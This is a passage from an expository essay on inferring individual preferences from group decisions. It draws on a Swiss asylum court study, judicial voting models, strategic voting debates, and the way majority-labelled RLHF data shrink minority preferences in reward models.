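| chair decides | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| mixture | 9.4 | 13 | 22.9 |

If the grant rate changes with the chair, the observer can reject the first three rules. But rotating the chair doesn't distinguish the last two. An observer who sees grant rates of 9.4, 13 and 22.9 percent could also conclude that the chair always decides and that these are the judges' preferred grant rates. To rule this out, the observer also needs to see the membership change. If a second lenient judge replaces the strict one, the median threshold rises to 35 percent. When the original lenient judge chairs, the mixture now predicts a grant rate of 35 percent, while the chair's rule still predicts 22.9 percent.

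This comparison works only if the appeals are alike on average. If the court sent stronger appeals to lenient judges, the model would attribute the higher grant rate to the judges.

### Near-random assignment

At the Swiss court, a program called the *Bandlimat* selects the three judges and decides who chairs. It considers the language and urgency of the case and the judges' mother tongues and workload. Taking language into account can give some judges stronger appeals than others, because asylum seekers from French-speaking countries may be more likely to apply in French-speaking Switzerland. Hangartner and colleagues therefore assume only that assignment is as good as random among appellants from the same country.

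The researchers tested this assumption with the 1,519 decisions in their sample that the court had published. The type of case and whether the appellant had legal representation strongly predicted the outcome. For example, appellants with a lawyer or paralegal were 11 percentage points more likely to win. If the assignment is unrelated to the strength of appeals, these characteristics should not predict the judges' leniency, measured by each judge's grant rate in other cases. Together, the characteristics did not significantly predict the leniency of the chair (*p* = 0.21) or of the median judge (*p* = 0.22).

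Considered separately, two of the twelve characteristics have estimates that differ from zero by about two standard errors or more in both tests. With so many comparisons, a few such results can occur by chance, so the joint test is more informative. Neither test can detect a link through case features that the researchers did not record.

People can also override the program. The Federal Administrative Court's *Trial panel*, a page on how the court forms its panels, lists a manual component alongside the automated one. Hangartner and colleagues found that the judge who served differed from the one first assigned in 129 of the 5,217 places on the panels they studied, or 2.5 percent. In those cases they used the judge first assigned. This protects the comparison against selective replacement, but it makes judges look slightly more alike than they are, because it attributes some decisions to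 judges who took no part in them.

The sample contains 1,739 of the 3,919 appeals that people submitted in 2007, all decided by panels of three judges. Among other exclusions, the researchers left out 942 appeals that a single judge decided. For most of these, they did not know who the other two judges would have been. Solo decisions may reveal a judge's preferences more directly, but they are comparable with panel decisions only if the two kinds of cases are alike. The panels granted 19.4 percent of the appeals in the sample, where "granted" includes any decision that might improve the appellant's position, such as sending the case back for another look.

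### Which rule fits best

A more flexible model can always fit the same data at least as well, so Hangartner and colleagues compared the rules by the *deviance information criterion* (DIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Lower values are better. Besides the plausible rules, they included three models that they expected to fail: one in which the second judge decides alone, one in which the third judge does, and a *null model* in which all judges have the same threshold.

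| Rule | DIC | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| mixture of chair and median | 1427.2 | −703.6 |
| chair | 1436.7 | −708.8 |
| median | 1437.1 | −707.2 |
| most lenient judge | 1450.5 | −714.8 |
| most restrictive judge | 1457.0 | −718.4 |
| second judge | 1480.9 | −730.7 |
| third judge | 1487.4 | −736.5 |
| null model | 1488.9 | −738.0 |

The null model's poor fit shows that it matters which judges hear a case. The rules in which the second or third judge decides fit little better, so the method can reject implausible rules. However, it cannot distinguish the rule in which the chair decides from majority rule. Their DIC values differ by only 0.4 in favour of the chair, and the log likelihood, which has no penalty for complexity, slightly favours majority rule.

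The mixture, which reduces to the chair's rule at λ = 1 and to majority rule at λ = 0, beats both by more than nine points. The estimate of λ is 0.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.77. The chair therefore seems to have more power than the other judges but not complete control. The interval is too wide to tell whether the chair has special influence seldom or most of the time.

With a λ of 0.45, chairs prevail against the majority in far fewer than 45 percent of all cases, because the chair is often the median judge and most appeals are so strong or so weak that the whole panel agrees. In the example, the moderate judge is the median, the strict judge disagrees with the median on 8 percent of appeals, and the lenient judge does so on 22 percent. If the three take turns as chair, the chair disagrees with the majority in 10 percent of cases and prevails in 45 percent of those, or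 4.5 percent of all cases. These judges are about as far apart as any on the court, so the figure would be lower on most real panels.

A single λ may also hide differences between chairs. Hangartner and colleagues estimated it separately for the more senior half of the judges, who had served for 14.8 years on average, and the more junior half, who had served for 4.8. They obtained 0.66 for senior chairs and 0.31 for junior ones. Colleagues may defer more readily to an experienced chair, but the intervals overlap widely, and the probability under the model that senior chairs have more power is 92 percent.

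### The judges' estimated preferences

Under the mixture, the most lenient judge would grant 34.7 percent of appeals by people from Sri Lanka, and the most restrictive 4.6 percent. The party averages below are also for appellants from Sri Lanka, since the chance of success depends on the country of origin. Most judges on the court belong to a political party, and the Swiss parliament elects them roughly in proportion to the parties' seats. Hangartner and colleagues also fitted a version with one threshold per party.

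| Judges' party | Preferred grant rate |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 20.3% |
| no party | 13.9% |
| Christian Democrats (centre) | 10.6% |
| Free Democrats (centre-right) | 8.0% |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 4.8% |

For each pair of neighbouring rows, the model gives a probability of 88 to 97 percent that the upper group is more lenient. The estimates for individual judges are less certain. The estimated preferred grant rate is 16.1 percent for the tenth most lenient judge and 8.4 percent for the tenth most restrictive, but there is a 9 percent chance that their true order is the reverse. Someone who used this method to expose judges could be fairly confident about those at the extremes but would often be wrong about those in the middle.

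As an outside check, the researchers compared the judges with members of the lower house of parliament, whose positions they estimated from public votes on asylum between 2007 and 2015. The four parties had the same order among members of parliament as among judges. Four parties can be ordered in 24 ways, so the probability of such a match by chance is 1/24, or about 4 percent. This is the strongest evidence that comparing the orders of four parties could provide, but it supports only the party averages, and judges of the same party often differ considerably.

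### The most lenient and strictest judges

Majority rule hides the preferences of the most lenient and the strictest judges, as it hid the lone dissenter among the five judges who sat in panels of three. The median judge's threshold decides a panel's majority vote, and the court's most lenient judge is never the median. An observer can identify the most lenient judge and tell that this judge's threshold is at least as high as the next one down, but not how much higher it is. Likewise, an observer can identify the strictest judge, but not how far that judge's threshold is below the next one up.

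The other rules conceal the preferences of different judges. If the most restrictive judge on each panel decides, the court's two most lenient judges never decide a case, because each always sits with someone stricter. If the most lenient judge decides, the two strictest judges never decide a case. Letting the chair decide is the only rule under which every judge's threshold counts, provided every judge chairs often enough.

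The mixture can put a number on the most lenient judge's preference because the chair sometimes decides. The estimate therefore depends heavily on λ. Take the lenient judge from the earlier example, whose panels grant 22.9 percent of appeals when she chairs, and suppose we know that the median threshold on those panels is 13 percent. Her own rate θ must satisfy

λθ + (1 − λ) × 13 = 22.9

With λ = 0.45, the chair would grant 35 percent of appeals if she decided alone. She would grant 26 percent with λ = 0.77, the upper end of the interval, and 71 percent with λ = 0.17, the lower end. The less power a chair has, the more extreme her preferences must be to explain the same change in the panels' decisions. The real model has more evidence, because each judge serves with many different colleagues, and it pulls each judge's estimate towards the average. Even so, a precise-looking figure for the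 most lenient judge on a court may depend mostly on how much power we assume the chair has.

### Shared or independent views of a case

The judges may also disagree about which appeals are stronger. One may be moved by evidence of torture, another by the risk of civil war. Hangartner and colleagues considered two extremes. In one, all judges rank the appeals identically, as the threshold model assumes. In the other, their views of different appeals from the same country are unrelated.

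The two assumptions fit the Swiss decisions equally well, because no appeal goes to two panels and both assumptions allow the same grant rates. Suppose one panel grants 10 percent of its appeals and another grants 15 percent. If they rank appeals the same way, they would disagree on only 5 percent, the appeals between their thresholds. If their views are independent, they would disagree on 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22 percent. With independent views, even two panels that both grant 10 percent would disagree on 18 percent.

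The distinction matters for assessing how fair the court is. Hangartner and colleagues estimated how often another panel would have decided an appeal differently, which they call the *inconsistency rate*. The rate is 8.4 percent if all judges rank the appeals alike and 26.9 percent if their views are independent. The researchers think the truth is closer to the lower figure, since judges probably agree to some extent about what makes an appeal strong. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about judges in general, and the decisions provide no evidence for it.

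The assumed rule matters much less for this result. If judges rank the appeals alike, the estimated inconsistency rate is 7.7 percent under majority rule and 7.8 percent under the chair's rule, close to the mixture's 8.4 percent. Each figure uses thresholds estimated under its own rule, so all three describe the same court under different assumptions about how it decides. Changing the court's actual procedure would have a larger effect. If chairs always decided, the rate would rise from 8.4 to 10.3 percent with the mixture's thresholds.

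Hangartner and colleagues note that they could estimate how far judges' views agree if they knew which decisions were unanimous and which were two to one, even without the names. Suppose three judges would each grant 20 percent of appeals. They always agree if they rank the appeals alike, but split two to one on 48 percent of appeals if their views are independent.

### Averages and the cost of dissent

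The closest forerunner of the Swiss study is Malecki's *Do ECJ judges all speak with the same voice?* (2012). It studies the European Union's highest court, which also publishes only collective judgments. As Hangartner and colleagues explain, Malecki assumed that a panel's threshold is the mean of its members' thresholds. This rule does not follow from any voting procedure, and Malecki used it because the median was harder to estimate at the time.

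The mean rule makes a judge's preferred grant rate easy to calculate. If a judge has preferred grant rate θ and randomly assigned colleagues with an average rate of *c*, that judge's panels have an average threshold of (θ + 2*c*)/3. If those panels grant 15 percent of appeals and the colleagues average 12 percent, then θ = 3 × 15 − 2 × 12, or 21 percent. Every judge's threshold, including the most extreme, can also be identified under the mean rule because each judge always has one third of the influence.

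Hangartner and colleagues also tried the mean rule on the Swiss data and got a log likelihood of −708.2, between those of the median and the chair. So three rules that give panel members very different amounts of power explain the decisions about equally well. A researcher who tried only one of them would see a reasonable fit and might have no reason to suspect that the decisions came from a different rule.

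Federal appeals courts in the United States publish each judge's vote, but judges may not always vote for the outcome they prefer. In *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, Fischman (2007) studied 1,892 asylum cases decided between 1992 and 2000 by three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. One judge voted for the asylum seeker 62 percent of the time and another only 4 percent, yet 95 percent of the decisions were unanimous. Fischman attributes the unanimity to a *cost of dissent*. A judge who dissents has to write a separate opinion and may annoy colleagues, and the majority has to respond to the dissent and faces a greater risk that a higher court will overturn the decision.

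In the model, judges have positions on a scale, with higher numbers for those more sympathetic to asylum seekers, and each case has a cutoff. Judges above the cutoff prefer to grant asylum, and the further judges are from it on either side, the more they dislike voting against their preference. Fischman estimates that a judge in the minority will do so to avoid dissenting if they are within 1.71 of the cutoff, and that judges in the majority will do so to avoid a colleague's dissent if they are within 1.36. The median Democratic and Republican appointees are only 0.85 apart.

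Suppose that in one case one judge is at 0 and two are at 2. If the cutoff lies between 0 and 2, a majority wants to grant asylum, but the outcome depends on how strongly each side feels.

| Cutoff of the case | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.64 | The minority judge gives way, and the panel grants asylum. |
| 0.64 to 1.71 | Both sides would rather give way than have a dissent, so whoever votes first decides. |
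| 1.71 to 2 | The majority gives way, and the panel refuses asylum. |

In the middle range, majority rule would always grant asylum, but the panel refuses it one time in three because the minority judge votes first that often.

Fischman could test for majority rule because case outcomes follow it if a dissent places no burden on the majority. The asylum data were clearly inconsistent with this assumption. In a second set of 977 sex discrimination cases, Fischman did not find a clear burden on the majority, so the unwritten rule may differ between types of cases within the same judicial system. According to Fischman's simulations, all three judges initially agreed in only about 49 percent of the asylum cases. When judges who initially disagreed compromised, they adopted the minority's position about a third of the time.

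These results suggest that the Swiss court's vote margins would need to be interpreted cautiously. If Swiss judges also avoid open disagreement, a three-to-none vote may conceal a dispute, and a researcher who assumed that the votes matched the judges' views would overestimate how much they agree.

The Swiss mixture is a rough substitute for Fischman's model when no dissents are visible. If judges are always willing to disagree, both models reduce to majority rule. If they are never willing to, every American decision is unanimous and every Swiss decision follows the chair's draft. But the mixture ignores how strongly the other two judges feel, so it cannot represent a judge who signs drafts in ordinary cases but contests them in important ones.

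*Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (Fischman 2011) reports that the consensus model fits asylum appeals substantially better than a model in which judges vote sincerely, and that roughly half of the cases could have had a different outcome with a different panel. The Swiss figure of 8.4 percent is instead the share of cases whose outcome would change if the court decided each one once more with a new panel, as Lauderdale explains in the UCL Uncovering Politics interview. The share that at least one possible panel would decide differently is larger, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

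### Evidence from outside the decisions

Researchers don't have to estimate everything from the decisions if they also have information about the judges or how they work together. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, a *judge-rapporteur* drafts each judgment, much as the chair does in Switzerland. *Ideology and Agenda Setting on the Court of Justice of European Union* (Hermansen and Voeten, 2025) models a panel that can amend the draft before voting. The model predicts that both the median judge and the drafter influence the ruling, and that the drafter has more influence when it is harder for the others to write an alternative.

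They tested this on challenges to the European Commission's competition decisions between 1990 and 2021. They estimated the judges' preferences from the economic leanings of the governments that had appointed them, rather than from the rulings. The court ruled more often for government intervention in the economy when the governments that had appointed the median judge and the drafting judge were further to the left. This supports a decision rule that combines drafter and median at a second court, and the method does not have to estimate preferences and the rule from the same decisions. However, a government's leanings are only a rough guide to those of the judge it appoints.

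Wijtvliet and Dyevre (2021) asked 46 competition law experts who knew the judges' work to rate the ideology of 51 judges of the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. In 655 competition and state aid cases, the pro-business score of a panel's median judge significantly predicted the decision. Such ratings could help researchers identify the decision rule without first inferring preferences from decisions, unless the experts formed their opinions from the same decisions that the ratings are supposed to explain.

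The wording of judgments may also show who shaped them. Fjelstul and Ovadek, in *Judicial Bargaining at the CJEU*, train machine learning models to recognise the writing styles of individual judge-rapporteurs, using all of the court's judgments from 1952 to 2021. They then use the models to identify sentences that another member of the panel is more likely to have written than the rapporteur. If a judgment has many such sentences, the rapporteur probably does not control the text alone, which would count against a rule in which only the drafter matters. But style shows who influenced the wording, not necessarily what result they preferred. A colleague may rewrite a paragraph for clarity, or change the outcome in conversation without contributing a sentence.

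### Reporting preferences under several rules

Researchers studying another group can, much as the Swiss researchers did, list the rules that the group's procedure makes plausible, including mixtures, and add a few that ought to fail. They can then estimate the members' preferences separately under each rule and compare the fits. DeepGroup needs no rule, so it skips these steps and can't show how the estimated preferences would change if the group used a different rule.

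The last step is to report the preferences inferred under every rule that remains plausible, not just the best-scoring one. For the Swiss court, the choice of rule hardly affects some conclusions but completely determines others.

| | Majority | Chair decides | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do preferences vary substantially and follow party lines? | yes | yes | yes |
| Inconsistency rate, if judges rank appeals alike | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
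| Most lenient judge's preference | lower bound only | can be estimated | can be estimated, but depends on λ |

The judges' exact order from lenient to strict also changes somewhat with the assumed decision rule. A newspaper could therefore report with some confidence that Social Democratic judges are more lenient than those of the Swiss People's Party, but it should not publish a ranking of individual judges based on a single model.

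The comparison can only find the best rule on the list. If Swiss panels used something like Fischman's rule, in which strong feelings can prevail over a majority, the mixture might still come first because it was the closest rule on the list. Gomberg's conditions for a given rule do not require a list of rival rules, but they assume that each member's preferences stay the same across decisions, whereas asylum appeals vary in strength.

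Hangartner and colleagues suggest that their method could also estimate the preferences of members of parliament who serve on several committees, or the abilities of students who work on projects in changing groups. The method would not suit coworkers who choose their own dinner companions, because their groups are far from random.

Under their agreement with the court, the researchers replaced the judges' names with codes and party labels, but they acknowledge that readers could still identify the judges from public information.

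## Checking the inferred preferences

Hangartner and colleagues' comparison with members of parliament could not show whether the estimate for any particular Swiss judge was right. To check individual estimates, an observer has to learn some members' preferences from a source other than the group decisions.

### Asking some of the members

The most direct check is to ask a random sample of members, in private, what they would choose on their own. Their answers do not depend on the observer's assumptions about rules or voting, so they can reveal mistakes in those assumptions. If a method correctly infers the favourite option of 70 out of 100 sampled members, its accuracy among all members is probably between 61 and 79 percent. A sample of this size is large enough to identify a useless method but too small to choose between two good ones.

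A question used to check an inferred preference has to ask about that same preference. To test DeepGroup's forecast for Ana as a group of one, a researcher should ask where she would eat alone, not which restaurant she would suggest to her colleagues. For judges, the equivalent would be to have each of them decide a set of case files alone. People who decline to answer are a problem because they may be the ones hiding their views. A committee member who has kept an unpopular view from colleagues may also keep it from a researcher.

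Researchers without individual answers can compare averages. *Inferring Population Preferences via Mixtures of Spatial Voting Models* (2016) estimates American voters' political preferences from aggregate election results, then compares the averages for congressional districts with how survey respondents described their own ideology. The two scales have different units, so the paper first compresses its estimates with a logarithm, which changes the distances between districts but not their order. A method could pass this check and still be wrong about many individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

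### Two simple guesses

An accuracy of 70 percent is hard to judge without knowing how accurate simple guesses would be without a model. One could guess that everybody wants the alternative that groups choose most often, or that each person wants whatever one of their own groups chose. Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari tested DeepGroup against similar guesses when predicting group decisions, but not when inferring members' favourites.

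Suppose people choose between noodles and pizza by majority vote, in random groups of three.

| Share who prefer noodles | Accuracy of guessing noodles for everyone | Accuracy of guessing one own group's decision | Share of pizza lovers whom the second guess finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 76% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 19% |

In the first population, a model with 74 percent accuracy would easily beat guessing noodles for everyone, but it would do worse than looking up a single dinner for each person. In the second, even 90 percent would be unimpressive. A common remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for noodle lovers and pizza lovers. Guessing noodles for everyone always has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, while the own-group guess gets 74 percent in the first population and 59 percent in the second.

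The comparison should use the same people for both methods. If the model and the guess agree about 80 of 100 people, only the other 20 can show which is better. Suppose the model is right about 13 of them and the guess about 7. This is only weak evidence that the model is better, because if the two methods were equally good, the model would still do at least this well 13 percent of the time.

### Uncertainty about each person

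Overall accuracy does not show which estimates to trust, so a method should also give the probability that each person's estimated favourite is correct. To test these probabilities, the observer can check whether, among people whose estimated favourite has a probability of about 80 percent, about 80 percent confirm it. A method that passes this test at every level of probability is *calibrated*.

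This check catches overconfidence. For example, a method that treats all profiles as equally likely beforehand should give each of the five judges whose ten panels all chose *a* a 5/6 probability of preferring *a*, not certainty.

DeepGroup's scores particularly need such a test. Training fits them to group decisions, so a score of 0.8 for a group of one need not mean an 80 percent chance that the person has that favourite. Training the network several times from different random starting values also helps. If Carla's estimated favourite changes from run to run, the observer should not rely on it. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all be wrong in the same way, for example by showing the five judges as unanimous.

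Two calibrated methods can differ in how much they reveal. One might give every member's estimated favourite a probability of 70 percent, while another gives 100 percent for half the members and 40 percent for the rest. Both are right 70 percent of the time, but only the second identifies members whose favourites are certain.

### Strategic voting

An observer who cannot ask members what they prefer has to rely on assumptions about how they vote, such as that they vote sincerely. But a voter may support their second choice to keep out their third. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that voting outcomes therefore cannot reveal what people want. Observers see the vote but not the reason for it, and as Riker wrote, "all we ever know are revealed tastes" (quoted in Mackie, *All Men Are Liars*). He concluded that manipulated outcomes are meaningless,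 and that the others are too because nobody can tell which outcomes were manipulated.

Mackie replies that Riker confuses what is possible in any single vote with what is possible in all votes together. In an analogy he borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, any banknote in someone's pocket may have the highest serial number, but they cannot all have it. We know that people sometimes misrepresent their preferences only because we know that at other times they do not. According to Mackie, a series of votes on similar issues can provide enough evidence to infer the preferences behind them, if voters are consistent and their desires are sufficiently alike. Public discussion provides further evidence of those preferences.

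Mackie later extended the argument in *Democracy Defended* (2003), calling Riker's position self-contradictory. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains one of the contradictions. Riker can hardly claim both that politicians often manipulate agendas and that preferences are unknowable, because a politician needs a good idea of what voters want to manipulate an agenda. Dowding still defends Riker's claim that no voting rule uniquely represents the will of the people, but inferring what Ana prefers doesn't require settling that question.

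Mackie is right about the logic, but his reply is less reassuring for reverse social choice because it concerns observers who know how people voted, whereas here they know only what groups decided. Even a long series of votes may not expose someone who always misrepresents their preferences in the same way. Suppose Ana likes curry best but knows that her colleagues will never agree to it, so she always votes for noodles to avoid pizza. Her votes would pass Gomberg's test of sincerity, which can only detect votes that change depending on who else is in the group. An observer would wrongly infer that she would choose noodles when eating alone, however many dinners the record contained.

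How often people vote strategically is uncertain. Dowding guesses that at most 5 to 10 percent of votes in elections are tactical, but adds that in a broader sense almost all are, because the person a voter would most like to elect is seldom on the ballot. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, thinks the potential for manipulation is much exaggerated and voters' preferences are "approximately knowable". A few percent of tactical votes in a national election may not much affect an estimate of public opinion, but a few tactical voters in a small committee can change the outcome.

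Dowding gives an example in which five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians use the Borda count to choose one of ten drinks. If everyone ranks the drinks sincerely, beer beats coffee by 61 points to 56. But if the theologians move beer from sixth place to last, below spirits that they like even less, beer falls to 45 points and coffee wins. An observer who assumed sincere Borda voting would rule out the members' true preferences, because beer would have won under them.

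Decisions between two alternatives are a safer guide to members' preferences, because in a single majority vote a member can never help their preferred option win by voting for the other one. Members may still trade votes across several decisions, or hide their disagreement to avoid conflict, as the American judges Fischman studied seem to have done.

### Preferences that change in discussion

Members may also change their minds or give way before the group decides. Aribarg, Arora and Kang (2010), in *Predicting Joint Choice Using Individual Data*, studied both processes (which they call *preference revision* and *concession*) in 214 parent-teenager pairs choosing a mobile phone. They measured each person's stated and inferred preferences, and experimentally varied how well the pair's preferences matched. Their model used these individual data to predict what the pair would prefer together.

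The predictions held up in tests. However, *Joint choice decisions* (Arora, 2010), a talk about the study, reports serious limitations in substituting individual preferences for joint preference. The same difficulty arises when inferring individual preferences from a joint choice. Suppose a pair chooses an expensive phone over a $79 one. The parent may have arrived at this choice in three ways.

| | Parent's preference before | Joint choice | Parent's preference afterwards |
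|---|---|---|---|
| agreed all along | expensive phone | expensive phone | expensive phone |
| revised | $79 phone | expensive phone | expensive phone |
| conceded | $79 phone | expensive phone | $79 phone |

A group can reach the same decision whether a member agreed from the start, revised their preference during the discussion, or conceded without changing it. A survey before the discussion would not distinguish revision from concession, and a survey afterwards would not distinguish revision from agreement, so researchers who want to know which occurred have to do both. The purpose of the estimate determines which answer they should compare it with. A shop that wants to recommend a parent's next phone needs the parent's later preference, while someone studying how much a teenager influenced the decision needs the earlier one.

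*Group Decision Making with Uncertain Outcomes* uses a fuller record to study how parents and children choose a type of high school. It combines each family's actual choice with survey answers about which school each person preferred, what they expected from each option, and who made the decision. The expectations matter because a parent and a child may want the same future but disagree about which school leads to it.

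Discussion also makes it harder to assume a particular decision rule. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* tested predictions of which travel destination a group would choose after talking. A model trained on other groups' choices predicted significantly better than standard rules for combining the members' ratings, and better than people who had seen the same ratings. If fixed rules predict choices less well than a trained model even when the members' preferences are known, an observer who assumes such a rule to infer preferences from a group's choice should expect errors too.

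### People who choose their own groups

The inference also assumes that groups form independently of what their members want. Friends who eat together tend to like the same food, and an observer who ignores this can mistake shared taste for influence. Suppose half of a company's staff like noodles and half like pizza, and they go out in groups of three that decide by majority vote. Ana likes noodles and Ben likes pizza.

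| Share of their companions who like noodles | Ana's groups choose noodles | Ben's groups choose noodles |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in random groups | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |

Ana has one vote, like everyone else. If she eats mostly with other noodle lovers, her groups choose noodles 96 percent of the time. An observer who believes that her companions are a random selection would expect only 75 percent if all votes were equal, and might wrongly attribute the difference to her influence. For her influence to explain it, Ana would have to decide alone at 84 percent of the dinners, since 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.96.

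The observer would also be wrong about Ben, who likes pizza but has friends who prefer noodles. His groups would have noodles at about 16 of 25 dinners. If his companions were random, that record would be 3⁷, or 2,187, times as likely for a noodle lover as for a pizza lover. Another 25 dinners like these would raise that ratio to nearly five million to one, so more data would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

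Estimating everyone's preferences together, as DeepGroup does, can partly correct for this. If Ben's friends also choose noodles when he is absent, the model can attribute some of his noodle dinners to their preferences. This does not help if the observer rarely sees those friends without him.

A survey of members can show whether people with the same favourite eat together more often than chance predicts. The observer can also look for dinners where chance decided who attended, such as when a colleague replaced someone who fell ill. If the estimates fit the ordinary dinners but not the chance ones, the observer has probably mistaken the companions' tastes for the member's own. The Swiss researchers needed such accidents less because a program assigned the judges.

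### Groups that fit a different theory from their members

An observer may attribute the wrong theory of choice to people. Chen and colleagues warn that a population whose members all satisfy one theory may behave collectively as if it satisfied a competing one. Larger samples, better data and repeated studies would not reveal the mistake, because it arises from combining different people's choices. In Condorcet's cycle, the classic example, the majority's preferences are circular even though no individual member's are.

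Choices about money over time can produce the same kind of illusion. Suppose that with each year of delay, a payment loses 10 percent of its remaining value to Ana and 50 percent to Ben, a pattern economists call *exponential discounting*. As a pair, they choose the option with the higher average value.

| Choice | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $135 in one year | 100 or 121.50 | 100 or 67.50 | 100 or 94.50 |
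| $100 in one year or $135 in two | 90 or 109.35 | 50 or 33.75 | 70 or 71.55 |

Ana always prefers to wait for the larger sum and Ben never does. As a pair, they take the smaller sum when it is available immediately, but wait for the larger one when both are a year further away. Neither member becomes more patient when the whole choice lies in the future, but an observer might infer from the pair's decisions that they do. Such a change is characteristic of *hyperbolic discounting*, a rival theory. *Decreasing impatience* (2021) proves, for a different way of combining people's preferences, that any pattern of this kind can come from a population of exponential discounters.

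The illusion depends on how the group decides. If a third colleague with a constant discount rate joined Ana and Ben and they decided by majority vote, each would vote the same way both times, so the group's choice would not change. Majority voting can produce Condorcet cycles instead.

To avoid attributing the pair's pattern to Ana, the observer has to ask her both questions, not ask her one and Ben the other. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang show how much can go wrong without such a check. They re-examined the experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979 to introduce prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. In one pair of problems, 82 percent of people made one choice in the first problem and 83 percent made another in the second. Together, the two choices contradict expected utility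 theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. These percentages alone imply only that between 65 and 99 percent of individuals gave answers that contradict the theory. Across twelve such effects, at most 77 percent of people can have shown all of them, and possibly nobody did.

### The overall pattern of opinion

A method may also be right about most individuals and still misrepresent the population. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, a benchmark from September 2026, measures this problem on platforms where thousands of people vote on one another's proposals. Nobody can read every proposal, so the platforms use models to fill in the missing votes. This task is easier than reverse social choice because the models can see some of each person's votes.

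The researchers tested several kinds of model on 14 consultations. Four of these were new and together had nearly 90,000 participants and about a million votes. Besides balanced accuracy on hidden votes, the researchers used three measures of how well a model preserves the collective pattern:

- The *approval rate hit ratio* is the share of proposals whose approval rate, with the missing votes filled in, lies within the 95 percent interval calculated from the observed votes.
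- *Consensus distortion* is the largest error in any participant group's approval of a proposal, averaged over proposals. The groups may be based on age or politics, for example.
- *Community stability* measures whether people who voted alike before the model filled in the gaps still form the same clusters afterwards. A score of 100 means that the clusters are identical, and about 0 that they match no better than chance.

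The model with the highest balanced accuracy ranked fifth on the hit ratio and on community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. Differences in balanced accuracy explained 5 to 14 percent of the variation in these three measures. No model kept more than 95 percent of proposals within their intervals in any consultation. The lowest average consensus distortion was 21.7 percentage points, and the highest average community stability was 22.9. Giving the models more votes per person improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion, but hardly changed the hit ratio or community stability.

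Some of these results may look worse than they are. The intervals treat the people who voted on a proposal as a random sample, so if people choose what to vote on, even a perfect model's predictions could fall outside them. Consensus distortion is hard to measure when votes are scarce. In two of the three consultations with data on participants' politics, proposals averaged only about six votes each, and the researchers set aside 15 percent of votes for testing. They excluded some proposals from the calculation, but chance could still account for part of the distortion.

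In reverse social choice too, a method can infer most people's preferences correctly and still get the overall distribution wrong. In the population where 90 percent prefer noodles, guessing that each person prefers what their group chose is right for 91 percent of people. But 97 percent of groups choose noodles, so this method estimates that less than 3 percent of the population prefers pizza, when the true figure is 10 percent. Majority decisions exaggerate the size of the majority, and a method that relies on them may do the same.

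An observer who sees no individual votes cannot calculate the hit ratio in the usual way, but can use survey answers instead. The survey can be anonymous, because the observer only has to compare the share of people who say they prefer pizza with the estimated share. If respondents also give their age or department, the observer can check whether the errors are concentrated in one group, as they are under consensus distortion.

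Checking community stability would require survey answers with names attached, but it could show whether DeepGroup infers similar preferences for people just because they often eat together. This error is especially likely here because each decision moves the members' embeddings together. If DeepGroup's clusters match the attendance lists better than they match the survey answers, its embeddings reflect who eats with whom rather than what they like.

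## Learning from aggregated human feedback

Companies that train AI chatbots ask many people which of two answers they prefer. They usually merge these choices before or during training, so the chatbot ends up with a single standard for what makes a good answer. Working out what individual raters preferred is then much like the problem court watchers face. How hard it is depends on how the company merged the choices.

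### Training a reward model

Each rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every answer a score. Let *r*(*y*) be the score of answer *y*. If a rater preferred *y*⁺ to *y*⁻, this choice adds

ln(1 + e^(−[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]))

to the training loss. That is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore raises the scores of answers that raters tend to choose. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

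*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF treats raters' conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared standard. If raters really want different things, fitting a single score to their choices amounts to using a voting rule, whether or not the developers intended this.

Developers' records come in three forms.

| Data | What the record contains |
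|---|---|
| majority labels | the answer that most members of a panel preferred |
| pooled comparisons | individual choices, without the raters' identities |
| identified comparisons | individual choices, each with the rater's name or code |

Strictly speaking, only majority labels are group decisions. A pooled comparison is one person's choice, which is combined with other people's choices only when the analyst fits a single reward model to all of them. When each comparison is linked to its rater, the analyst can see what each rater chose and only has to predict how they would choose in comparisons they didn't judge.

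Developers often know which rater made each comparison but discard that information. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the usual practice of combining several raters' choices into one before training, by majority vote or a similar rule. Researchers also use panels to evaluate finished models. For *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, twelve people in three groups of four judged 200 pairs of results. Each group decided by majority vote, and a second majority vote combined the three groups' decisions. Since the groups never changed, their decisions could not have shown which member had which preferences.

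### How majority labels shrink a minority

Suppose 30 percent of a large pool of raters prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. A random panel of three prefers the short answer if at least two of its members do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The minority's preference appears in only 21.6 percent of the labels. This falls to 16.3 percent with panels of five and 9.9 percent with panels of nine.

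The reward model then exaggerates how popular long answers are. With enough data, the reward gap between long and short answers approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their shares of the labels. The gap is 0.85 for individual choices, 1.29 for panels of three and 1.64 for panels of five.

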